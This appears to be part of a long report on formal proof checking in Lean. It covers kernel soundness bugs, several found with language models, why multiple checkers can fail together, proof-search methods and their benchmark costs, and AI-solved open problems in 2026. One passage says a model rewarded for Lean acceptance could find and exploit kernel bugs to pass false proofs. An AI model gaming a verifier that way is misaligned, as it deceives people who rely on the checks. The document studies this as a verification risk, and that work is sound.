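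*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. For some complicated type definitions, the kernel first creates a simplified auxiliary type. This step dropped parameters that the definition did not use, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. The elaborator does check them, so ordinary source text could not trigger the bug, but a metaprogram could bypass the elaborator and send a definition straight to the kernel. De Moura classed the bug as an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. Comparator could not stop the exploit, because the exported proof still contained the faulty definition and the official kernel failed in the same way when it ran in the separate process.

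Nanoda did check those parameters, but the older version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and it had a fix a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted, in the place that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

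More bugs followed in August. The release of 10 August fixed three further soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator. On 21 August another release closed three more routes to a proof of False, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel sometimes could not tell whether an expression was a proposition. It then treated the answer as "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped a safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that resulted.
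- The kernel stored the results of earlier equality tests in a way that made later results depend on the order of the questions. A crafted input used this inconsistency to produce a recursor that contradicted itself. An OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both.
- A counter in Lean's runtime system, the code that manages memory for Lean programs, could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel's memory then became corrupted. Checkers that do not run on Lean's runtime were safe.

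The same release required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

None of these kernel exploits is likely to be triggered by accident. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three from OpenAI need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who only check their own code. A language model that writes ordinary proof steps would be very unlikely to trigger one. A model that can write metaprograms and gets a reward whenever Lean accepts its file could find one, so it is safer to treat its proofs as untrusted, especially since language models helped to find most of the bugs described here.

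### Can several checkers fail together?

A bug in one checker would matter little if two or three checkers examined every proof and their errors were independent. Two checkers that each pass one wrong proof in a million would then both pass only one in a trillion, so a search that produced a billion wrong proofs would have a 0.1% chance of getting one past both.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the checkers fail independently. If the second checker accepted one in a hundred of the wrong proofs that the first accepts, both would accept one wrong proof in a hundred million, or about ten in a billion.

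The checkers' bugs are likely to overlap somewhat, partly because some checkers share code. lean4lean's handling of type definitions is ported from the official kernel, so it had the Collatz bug too. Other checkers are derived from nanoda, including Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* and *Checker "nanobruijn"*. Claude made all the changes that turned nanoda into nanobruijn, and if the same few language models write many of the new checkers, those checkers may well have similar mistakes even where their code differs.

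Separately written checkers can share a misunderstanding because they have no complete written specification to follow. Breitner observed that checker authors have little to rely on besides the behaviour of the official kernel. Anyone who copies that behaviour faithfully will copy some of its mistakes. This may be why nanoda accepted the bogus proof that exploited the kernel's faulty test for propositions. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have that bug, so it would have been the useful second checker for that proof. An up-to-date nanoda would have been the useful one in the Collatz case.

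Checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena also tend to make the same errors. Nine of the 36 entries, most of them experimental, wrongly accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. These fell on 14 different tests, compared with about 25 if each checker's errors had fallen on random tests. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which targets the rules for recursors. Some of the overlap arises because the nine include two pairs of related programs. The rest suggests that parts of Lean's logic are easy to get wrong whoever writes the code. Many of Iyengar's language-model judges similarly passed the same wrong answers. One of the six checkers that accepted the recursor proof is a kernel that Claude Code wrote entirely on its own. It is supposed to be "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*,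 but it accepted two invalid proofs.

The Collatz case exposed a different weakness, which would exist even if checkers never shared a bug. Multiplying the error rates makes sense for wrong proofs that arise without regard to the checkers, but not when a person or program looks for bugs in each checker separately and then combines them in one proof. If it takes a million attempts to find a bug in each of two checkers, the total is two million attempts, not the trillion that multiplying would suggest. The same file also has to trigger both bugs, which was easy in this case because Lean's kernel ignored part of the proof, and that part could hold whatever the old nanoda wrongly accepted.

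De Moura drew a more favourable conclusion from the same facts, that checking with an independent kernel still works for people who keep both programs up to date. Fooling both checkers took two distinct bugs, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. He is right that a second checker helps a great deal. It makes accidental errors very unlikely to survive, and it forces an attacker to find more bugs and use them before anyone fixes them. But it protects far less well against a search that targets the checkers than the multiplied error rates suggest, and language models are making such searches easier.

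### Checkers with a proof of soundness

Tests and extra checkers can only catch errors on the proofs that someone tries. A mathematical proof that a checker is sound covers every input, including those an attacker designs. It would therefore remove the weakness that the Collatz disproof exploited, at least in the parts of the checker that the soundness proof covers.

Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker written in Lean and a formal account of Lean's logic, and uses them to prove parts of the kernel correct. The work had already uncovered one soundness bug, which the developers then fixed. But the proof was only partial, and Lean4Lean still had the Collatz bug in 2026, in the code for type definitions that it had taken from the official kernel.

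Checkers for simpler kinds of proof can be completely verified. SAT solvers are programs for problems like 3-SAT, and many output a proof when no choice of true and false meets all the conditions. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers for such proofs whose proof system and code, including optimisations, have both been proved sound. The annual SAT competitions use these checkers on the solvers' output. The rules for these proofs are far simpler than Lean's, so the existence of verified SAT checkers does not mean that full verification of Lean's kernel is close.

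Even a complete proof would leave some things to trust. It would show that the checker follows a formal description of Lean's logic, but that description could contain a mistake. An error in the program that reads the exported file could also change the meaning of a theorem. Unless the proof extends to the compiled program, it also leaves out everything beneath the source code. The overflowing counter and the faulty arithmetic library were both at that level, so both could have occurred despite a soundness proof of the kernel's algorithm. In another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one contributor wrote that verification all the way down to the hardware was still very far off.

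Using Lean's kernel to check a proof that a Lean checker is sound is also circular, because a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. This is unlikely to happen by accident, and checking the same proof with other programs makes it even less likely. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies that Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a proof that the whole kernel is sound has to assume something stronger than Lean's own axioms.

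## Searching for proofs in Lean

Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a finished proof. A search that used only this result couldn't distinguish a proof that is one line short from nonsense. But Lean also reports which line failed and why, what is left to prove after each step, and whether a theorem would follow from lemmas that nobody has proved yet. Proof search methods differ mainly in how much of this information they use. Barring bugs, the reports are correct, but they describe only what an attempt has achieved so far, so whether an unfinished attempt is worth continuing is still a guess.

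Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. The MiniF2F test set has 244 problems from school competitions, the hardest of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad. PutnamBench has 660 problems (672 in some versions) from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. FormalQualBench has 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams in mathematics.

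### Sampling whole proofs

The simplest method is to sample complete proofs repeatedly, as described earlier. The model usually reasons at length in ordinary language before writing each proof. Because every attempt starts from scratch, the search depends only on whether Lean accepts each proof, and there is no need to estimate how good an unfinished one is.

In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a family of models this way. They counted an attempt only if Lean reported no errors, the proof contained no `sorry`, and the original statement appeared word for word in the output. The last condition stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead. Attempts on PutnamBench averaged about 18,700 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them reasoning.

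Starting from scratch prevents an early mistake from carrying over into the next attempt, but it also discards the correct parts of a failed attempt.

### Searching one step at a time

In a tree search, the model proposes a single tactic. Lean runs it and returns either an error or the goals that remain, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. The search can then try several next tactics from the same point or branch off from an earlier one. It drops illegal tactics immediately.

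The tactic `rfl` cannot prove the theorem 0 + n = n. The tactic `induction n` replaces it with two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + succ m = succ m with the hypothesis that 0 + m = m. The first follows by `rfl`. For the second, the definition of addition turns 0 + succ m into succ (0 + m), and the hypothesis turns that into succ m. The tactic `cases n` gives the same two goals but without the hypothesis, so the second reduces to 0 + m = m, which is the original theorem again. Lean accepts both tactics and doesn't indicate that only `induction n` makes progress.

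How much a tree search saves depends on how well it can tell such steps apart. In the earlier example, where a theorem has a single 50-step proof and each step has a one-in-ten chance of being found, sampling whole proofs would take about 10^50 attempts. A search that could immediately identify every right step would need about 500 proposals. Lean confirms only that a step is legal, so an evaluation function has to estimate which branches are worth exploring further.

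*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) computes such a score from Lean's verdicts alone. It stores a proof as a graph, in which a goal can have several alternative steps and each step can leave several subgoals. A proved goal scores 1, and an open goal with no steps scores 0. Any other goal gets the score of its best step, and a step's score is the average of its subgoals' scores. The theorem's score reaches 1 exactly when the proof is complete, and it never falls as the graph grows.

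The score is still an imperfect guide to which partial proofs will work. In the example, `induction n` and `cases n` both score 1/2 once `rfl` has closed the first goal, though the first proof is nearly finished and the second has made no real progress. ProofEvolve therefore sometimes extends lower-scoring partial proofs and keeps proofs of different depths and styles. In its tests, the scores in failed searches typically rose for a while and then levelled off below 1.

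Checking every step also takes many calls to Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's step-by-step prover, solved 56% of PutnamBench using roughly 500 days of computing per problem on one Google chip.

### Repairing a failed proof

A third method goes back to complete proofs but uses Lean's error messages. The model gets the failed proof with each message inserted at the line it refers to, and writes a corrected version. If that fails too, the search can repair it again, repair an older attempt, or start a new proof.

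In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained two existing provers to repair failed proofs. They paired wrong and right proofs of the same theorem by the same prover, had a Claude model explain how to turn the wrong proof into the right one, and trained the prover on the result. Each repair starts from only the latest failed proof, so the prompt stays short however many repairs came before.

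Repairing a failed proof is worthwhile when it is more likely to succeed than writing a new one from scratch, which is often not the case on easy problems. Li, Tian and Wang took 26 MiniF2F problems that the base model Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved only after 5 to 64 attempts. With 64 attempts at each problem, their trained version solved 20 by always starting from scratch and 16 by always repairing. On the 38 problems that the base model had not solved in 64 attempts, starting from scratch solved 4 and repairing solved 5. Choosing at random between starting from scratch and repairing any earlier failed proof solved 7. These counts are small, but it is plausible that repair helps more on harder problems.

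They also trained an evaluation function to choose which attempt to repair. It learned from pairs of attempts to prefer the one that had been closer to a success in earlier searches, and to prefer a fresh start over a failed attempt that had never led to a success. With this function, the trained prover solved 10 of the 38 hard problems. On PutnamBench, with 256 attempts per problem, the function raised the number of problems solved only from 104 to 110, so most of the benefit came from repair itself.

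Lean's error messages show where a proof failed, but often not how to fix it. On the hard MiniF2F problems, a fifth of the errors came from `linarith`, a tactic that proves inequalities by combining known ones, and the prover fixed fewer than one in a thousand of those. It fixed about 4% of the errors in which Lean could not work out a required property of a type. If an inequality doesn't follow from the facts established so far, the proof probably needs a different idea, which the error message doesn't provide.

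### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Proofs of hard theorems can take thousands of lines of Lean, far more than a model can reliably write in one attempt. A common remedy is to write a sketch, which states lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs and then derives the theorem from them in a main proof. Lean can check the main proof immediately. A successful check guarantees that proving the lemmas would be enough, but the lemmas may be false or no easier to prove than the theorem.

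Proving good lemmas separately greatly reduces the amount of search. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas of equal length and the model gets each one right half the time. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds about once in a thousand tries. A search that keeps each lemma once Lean accepts it needs about twenty lemma attempts, which is as much text as two complete proofs.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 works this way. One language model writes a proof in ordinary language, and another turns it into a sketch made up of lemmas. A third tries to prove or disprove each lemma, and can compile lemmas, search Mathlib and run Python. If it disproves a lemma, the system revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system splits the lemma into smaller ones, up to four levels deep. If this fails, the system restarts the search from the original theorem, keeping the lemmas it has already proved. Hilbert,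 an earlier system, also splits hard goals recursively, using a general reasoning model for the mathematics and a specialised model for the Lean proofs.

Choosing the lemmas takes judgement. To train the sketch-writing model, Chen and colleagues rewarded a sketch only if Lean accepted its structure, it had at least three lemmas, and a language model rated it highly enough. The rating depended partly on whether the lemmas were easier than the theorem, and any lemma that a language model judged false disqualified the sketch. Lean still rejects invalid proofs when the language model's judgements are wrong, but the sketch-writing model can learn from those errors to write sketches that waste a great deal of computation.

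Li, Zhu and Ren (2026), in *MerLean-Prover*, trace one such search in detail. Their system keeps a written plan of lemmas and works through it in order. When it gets stuck, separate calls to a language model decide whether the current lemma is false as stated or needs splitting. For a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups, the plan began with 6 statements and ended with 32. One check showed that a helper lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. Another showed that a file that compiled without errors proved a weaker statement than the planned lemma.

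An unlucky plan can make a search take much longer. Eight runs on another theorem, Banach–Stone, took 3.3 to 4.4 hours each and used about 16 statements on average. A separate trial run took 17 hours and used 58 statements, possibly because its plan relied on facts that Mathlib covers poorly.

Lemmas and proofs from one search can also help with another. Ye and colleagues built a library of 5,546 proofs that a Qwen model had written, then gave the same model one attempt at each of 744 other theorems. It proved 49.5% without help and 53.4% when given the eight most relevant proofs, as chosen by a retrieval program. With eight random proofs it proved 49.6%, so the benefit came from choosing relevant ones.

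### What a larger budget buys

Leang and colleagues compare their 32-billion-parameter model with two earlier provers on the 672-problem version of PutnamBench. The table shows how many problems each model solved with a given number of attempts per problem. With repair, each Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt consists of up to three rounds of writing.

| Prover | 32 attempts | 64 | 184 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
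| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 22 | – | – | 47 | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 43 | – | – | – | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair | 57 | – | 86 | – | – |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 48 | 59 | – | 88 | 93 |

Pythagoras-Prover solved 45 more problems when the number of attempts rose from 32 to 2,048. That is six doublings, so it gained an average of 7.5 problems per doubling. It gained 11 from the first doubling, about 7 from each of the next four, and 5 from the last. With numbers this small, the slowdown could be chance. If the gain stayed at 7.5 per doubling, solving the remaining 579 problems would take about 77 more doublings, or about 10^23 times as many attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gained 5 problems per doubling.

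The number of attempts is a poor measure of the budget for systems that call Lean while they work. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive pointed out in January 2026 that the k in pass@k is no longer well defined once a model can compile, read the errors and revise within one attempt. Developers therefore report chip time, calls or money, which are hard to convert into one another.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems with a budget of 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem. Over the range that Chen and colleagues tested, each doubling of computation added about the same number of solved problems. The extra computation went into both wider and deeper searches. The system found most of its proofs within the first few hours, and the last ones took up to 53 hours.

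ProofEvolve's budget study gave a less encouraging result. Ye and colleagues raised the budget from 3 to 24 model calls per problem, and raised the limits on Lean calls, tokens and time along with it. They tested eight configurations of models with publicly available weights on 485 problems, three times each. With one Qwen model, the average number of steps that Lean accepted rose from about 1.3 per problem to 6.4. But across all configurations, the 11,640 runs scheduled at each budget produced only 28 finished proofs at the smallest budget, covering 2 problems, and 44 at the largest, covering 10. Several configurations solved no more problems at the largest budget than at the smallest, and some deeper runs crashed before recording a result, so Ye and colleagues do not claim that every model improves steadily. The large rise in accepted steps with so few finished proofs suggests that accepted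 steps are a poor measure of how close a search is to a finished proof.

MerLean-Prover, running on Claude Opus 4.7, solved 10 of the 23 FormalQualBench theorems, one of them 40 minutes over the four-hour limit. The best earlier open-source system, OpenGauss, solved 8. MerLean-Prover's cost averaged $118.35 per solved theorem and ranged from $10 to $274. It cost more than OpenGauss on all four theorems for which both systems' costs are known, up to 4.6 times as much. The average excludes the 13 theorems it failed to prove. If each failure used the full four hours at the same hourly cost, the total would be about $430 per solved theorem.

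Aleph leads PutnamBench, having solved all 672 problems by 25 August 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average cost of $73.98 per problem, including failed attempts, and a maximum of $1,468.74. The company first set a limit of $100 per problem, then raised it in stages for the remaining problems. The cheapest proof cost nine cents, and the number of calls to Lean ranged from 4 to 37,061. Anyone with the proofs can check them in Lean, but the cost figures come only from the company.

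### More attempts or a better prover

Li, Tian and Wang compared repair with fresh sampling on 660 PutnamBench problems, giving both the same number of attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 32 problems with 64 fresh attempts per problem and 41 with 256. The version they trained to repair proofs, guided by the evaluation function, solved 63 and 110 with the same numbers of attempts. Quadrupling the fresh attempts added 9 problems, while switching to repair at 64 attempts added 31. If fresh sampling kept gaining 4.5 problems per doubling, it would need between 7,000 and 8,000 attempts per problem to solve 63.

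Extra training alone doesn't explain the difference, because a version trained on additional complete proofs, but not on repairs, solved only 44 problems with 256 attempts. When the search randomly chose which attempts to repair, it wrote 476 million tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 925 million for fresh sampling. It read over nine times as many tokens as fresh sampling, but reading a token takes much less computation than writing one.

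Leang and colleagues are more sceptical of repair. They compare the 88 problems that Pythagoras-Prover solved with 1,024 fresh attempts with the 86 that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with 184 attempts and repair. Their cost measure counts how often the model has to look back at earlier text. To write a tokens after a prompt of m tokens, it looks back

m·a + a(a + 1)/2

times. By this measure the two searches cost about the same, 1.85 × 10^11 and 1.95 × 10^11 per problem. Counting only the tokens written, however, the fresh attempts cost about 60% more. The comparison is also between two different models, so it can't settle which method is better. The experiment by Li, Tian and Wang is the stronger evidence, because it starts from the same base model. Their repairs also use much shorter prompts, which may be why repair looks cheaper in their results.

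Scores from different papers are risky to compare, even for the same model. In the table above, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems with 32 fresh attempts, but it solved only 32 problems with 64 attempts when Li, Tian and Wang ran it. They used a different version of Lean, and other settings may have differed too.

Better models also bring large gains. Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which has about 20 times as many parameters, solved 47 with 1,024. Part of the saving reflects work done in advance, because Leang and colleagues trained Pythagoras-Prover on about 800,000 Lean-checked examples whose proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2.

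Ye and colleagues compared several search methods on part of PutnamBench, using Claude Opus 4.8 and matched budgets for all of them. A basic loop of reasoning and tool use solved 35% of the problems, their version of Hilbert solved 55.5%, and their own system, ProofEvolve, solved 71.2%. Because they reimplemented the competing systems, those may have performed below their best. On 60 olympiad-level problems, the full ProofEvolve solved 32 on average. It solved 14 without reuse of proved results, 11 without splitting goals, and 9 without repair, so these three techniques seem to work best together.

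A good search method doesn't make up for a weak model. ProofEvolve solved very few problems in the budget study, where it ran on weaker models. In tests of MerLean-Prover on four theorems, the small model Claude Haiku failed on two, even with 12 hours for each. On another, it needed nine statements where Opus needed three, and the proof cost $26 instead of $14, even though Haiku's price per token was 15 times lower.

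### Why growth must slow near 100%

Log-linear growth can't continue for long on a fixed set of problems. A search that has solved 580 of 660 problems and gains 50 with each doubling of computation would solve the rest in less than two more doublings.

The mixture of difficulties behind the power laws described earlier suggests a more gradual bend. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−a), each doubling of k solves a fixed fraction of the remaining problems, 1 − 2^(−a). While most problems are unsolved, each doubling therefore solves nearly the same number. Pythagoras-Prover's overall gain corresponds to about 1.2% of the remaining problems per doubling, which would mean 7.7 problems in the first doubling and 7.3 in the sixth, too small a difference to distinguish from a straight line. The same rule produces a sharp slowdown once few problems remain.

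Aleph's earlier results show that the slowdown can be misleading. *Compile to Compress* lists Aleph as solving 500 problems with a limit of $100 each, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. Raising the limit to $400 added 137 problems, about 80% of those still unsolved. Raising it to $1,400 added only 31, but these were nearly 90% of the problems that remained. Neither percentage measures scaling cleanly, because the benchmark grew by 12 problems and some statements changed between the runs.

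MiniF2F has the same problem. With 64 times as many attempts, Pythagoras-Prover solved only 8 more problems there, but only 25 had been unsolved before. Leang and colleagues also compared four provers on the test set. All four solved the same 203 problems and failed on the same 22, so only the other 19 could distinguish them.

Errors in the benchmark matter more as scores rise. While working on PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 statements that did not match the original problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all the corrections. That is about 4% of the problems, which equals the gap between a score of 96% and a perfect score.

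High scores may also partly reflect memorisation. When Leang and colleagues altered the MiniF2F statements, the 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, and every other model they tested lost accuracy too. They checked that the altered statements were well formed, but not that each one was provable, so unprovable statements could also explain the drop. Results on new problems suggest that memorisation plays a limited part. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved 8 of that year's 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other 4 in the following days.

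Once several systems score 100% on a benchmark, it can separate them only by cost. ProofBench, which Epoch AI describes as 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, gives a model up to 40 turns to produce a proof that Lean accepts. On 29 October, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four models tied at 100%, with costs of $0.56 to $2.70 per problem shown for three of them. We can't tell from these scores whether ten times the budget would let any of the models prove harder theorems. PutnamBench can no longer test this for Aleph either, but it still can for Pythagoras-Prover, which has 579 problems left to solve.

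## Open problems solved with machine-checked proofs

Open problems are a harder test of search than competition benchmarks, because no solution exists for a model to have memorised. Exact checking is also more valuable for them, because there is no reference answer to compare with, and human referees could otherwise have to read a thousand plausible but wrong proofs before a model succeeds. Language models solved many open problems in 2026, including some famous ones. However, most of the evidence comes from AI companies that chose which results to announce, and the best controlled experiment had far more modest results.

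### Sixty-eight Erdős conjectures on a fixed budget

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the unsolved problems. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and chose only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them.

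*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives a model a conjecture as a Lean statement and asks it to prove either the statement or its negation, so the task can be solved even if the conjecture is false. The model gets one attempt, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but has Lean, Mathlib, a computer algebra system and 476,000 mathematics papers. It can run Lean as often as it likes, so it can use Lean to guide its search as well as to check its results. Comparator then checks the final proof, allowing only the three standard axioms.

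A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

The test software mistakenly charged GPT-6 Astra at an older model's prices, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. The larger budget let the model settle one more conjecture, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score.

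That conjecture was number 1 on Bloom's list, and Erdős had worked on it since 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two have this property, so the subsets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have sixteen different sums. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has it too, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers could never be less than some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, though the proof doesn't show how large n must be.

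Epoch AI ran further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, the model solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
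| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cost of solving the same problem varied a lot between attempts. On conjecture 74, a $100 limit would have stopped four of the six successful attempts, and a $200 limit would have stopped two.

The chance of success varied even more between problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in every attempt and three others in only some attempts. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the rest and solved none of them. If each of those attempts had a 5% chance of success, the probability of all 172 failing would be about 1 in 7,000. The chance per attempt was therefore probably well below 5% for most of these conjectures, and a few more attempts at the same price would have been unlikely to help.

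All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions. Such diminishing returns are to be expected when problems differ widely in difficulty, but five solutions from a changing setup are too few to fit a curve.

A better model seems to have made more difference. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes the five from Epoch AI's own attempts, and many of the others come from an unreleased OpenAI model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation that model used on these problems, so the comparison is imperfect.

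The benchmark may also understate what the models can do, because it gives no credit for a correct argument that a model can't write in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite but Mathlib lacked. A model with a $300 budget could find an argument like that and still fail because it couldn't afford to formalize it.

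### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form, even if the fluid starts at rest, the force pushing it is smooth, and its energy stays finite.

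OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. The search began on 1 September, after researchers at the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with its group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

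The first success was on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity in them after about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and produced a proof about 88 hours after the search began.

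According to OpenAI, Lean was used only at this stage, when GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. During the search, the agents, the researchers and Codex had to judge which unfinished ideas were worth pursuing, and no exact checker could do that for them. If they had misjudged the Euler result, most of the agents might have kept working on problems they never solved.

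People chose the problem, allocated the agents and timed the exchanges between groups. They also contributed much of the mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown how to build singularities from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their constructions needed a force that was not smooth, and the remaining step was to remove that defect, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

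Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI models to work on closely related problems, and they were the source of the rumours. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution uses a similar method to theirs, but that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs. OpenAI says it did not see their work before they released it. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

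The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems. Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars. These totals include failures, which makes them more informative than most. But OpenAI did not publish a list of the problems its agents tried and failed to solve. It also did not publish results from similar searches with fewer agents, so we can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have found the Navier–Stokes proof in a month, or at all.

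### 722 manuscripts from a single model

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. A group can include consequences or alternative proofs of its main result, so there are fewer solved problems than manuscripts. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. On average, each result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

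This search involved much less human steering than the Navier–Stokes work, at least after someone had chosen the 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to the standard procedure, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one about a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

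Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof shortly after the release. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign. OpenAI warned that some of the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain mistakes, so readers still have to check those themselves.

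The 372 groups of results from 4,000 open problems do not imply a success rate of about 9%, because a group is not the same as a problem, some groups may contain errors, and the 4,000 problems were not a random sample. The three-hour figure is an average over results, so it excludes attempts that produced nothing. If every one of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the search used about 32 hours per group of results. That would be about ten times the reported figure, but still remarkably little time for research mathematics.

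### The Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. Up to a trillion, the formula gives about 37.6 billion, which is off by only 38,262. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would guarantee that such errors always stay small. At a trillion, it implies an error of at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

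On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, the same claim about a wider family of functions. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no readable proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he had also produced a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too unreadable to release.

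The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about polynomials. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations have few solutions. He constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as x^5 is zero five times over at 0. A polynomial's degree limits its total number of zeros, so there cannot be many solutions if each one accounts for many of those zeros. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros were repeated. Whole numbers have no comparable derivative, so Alpöge instead uses a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

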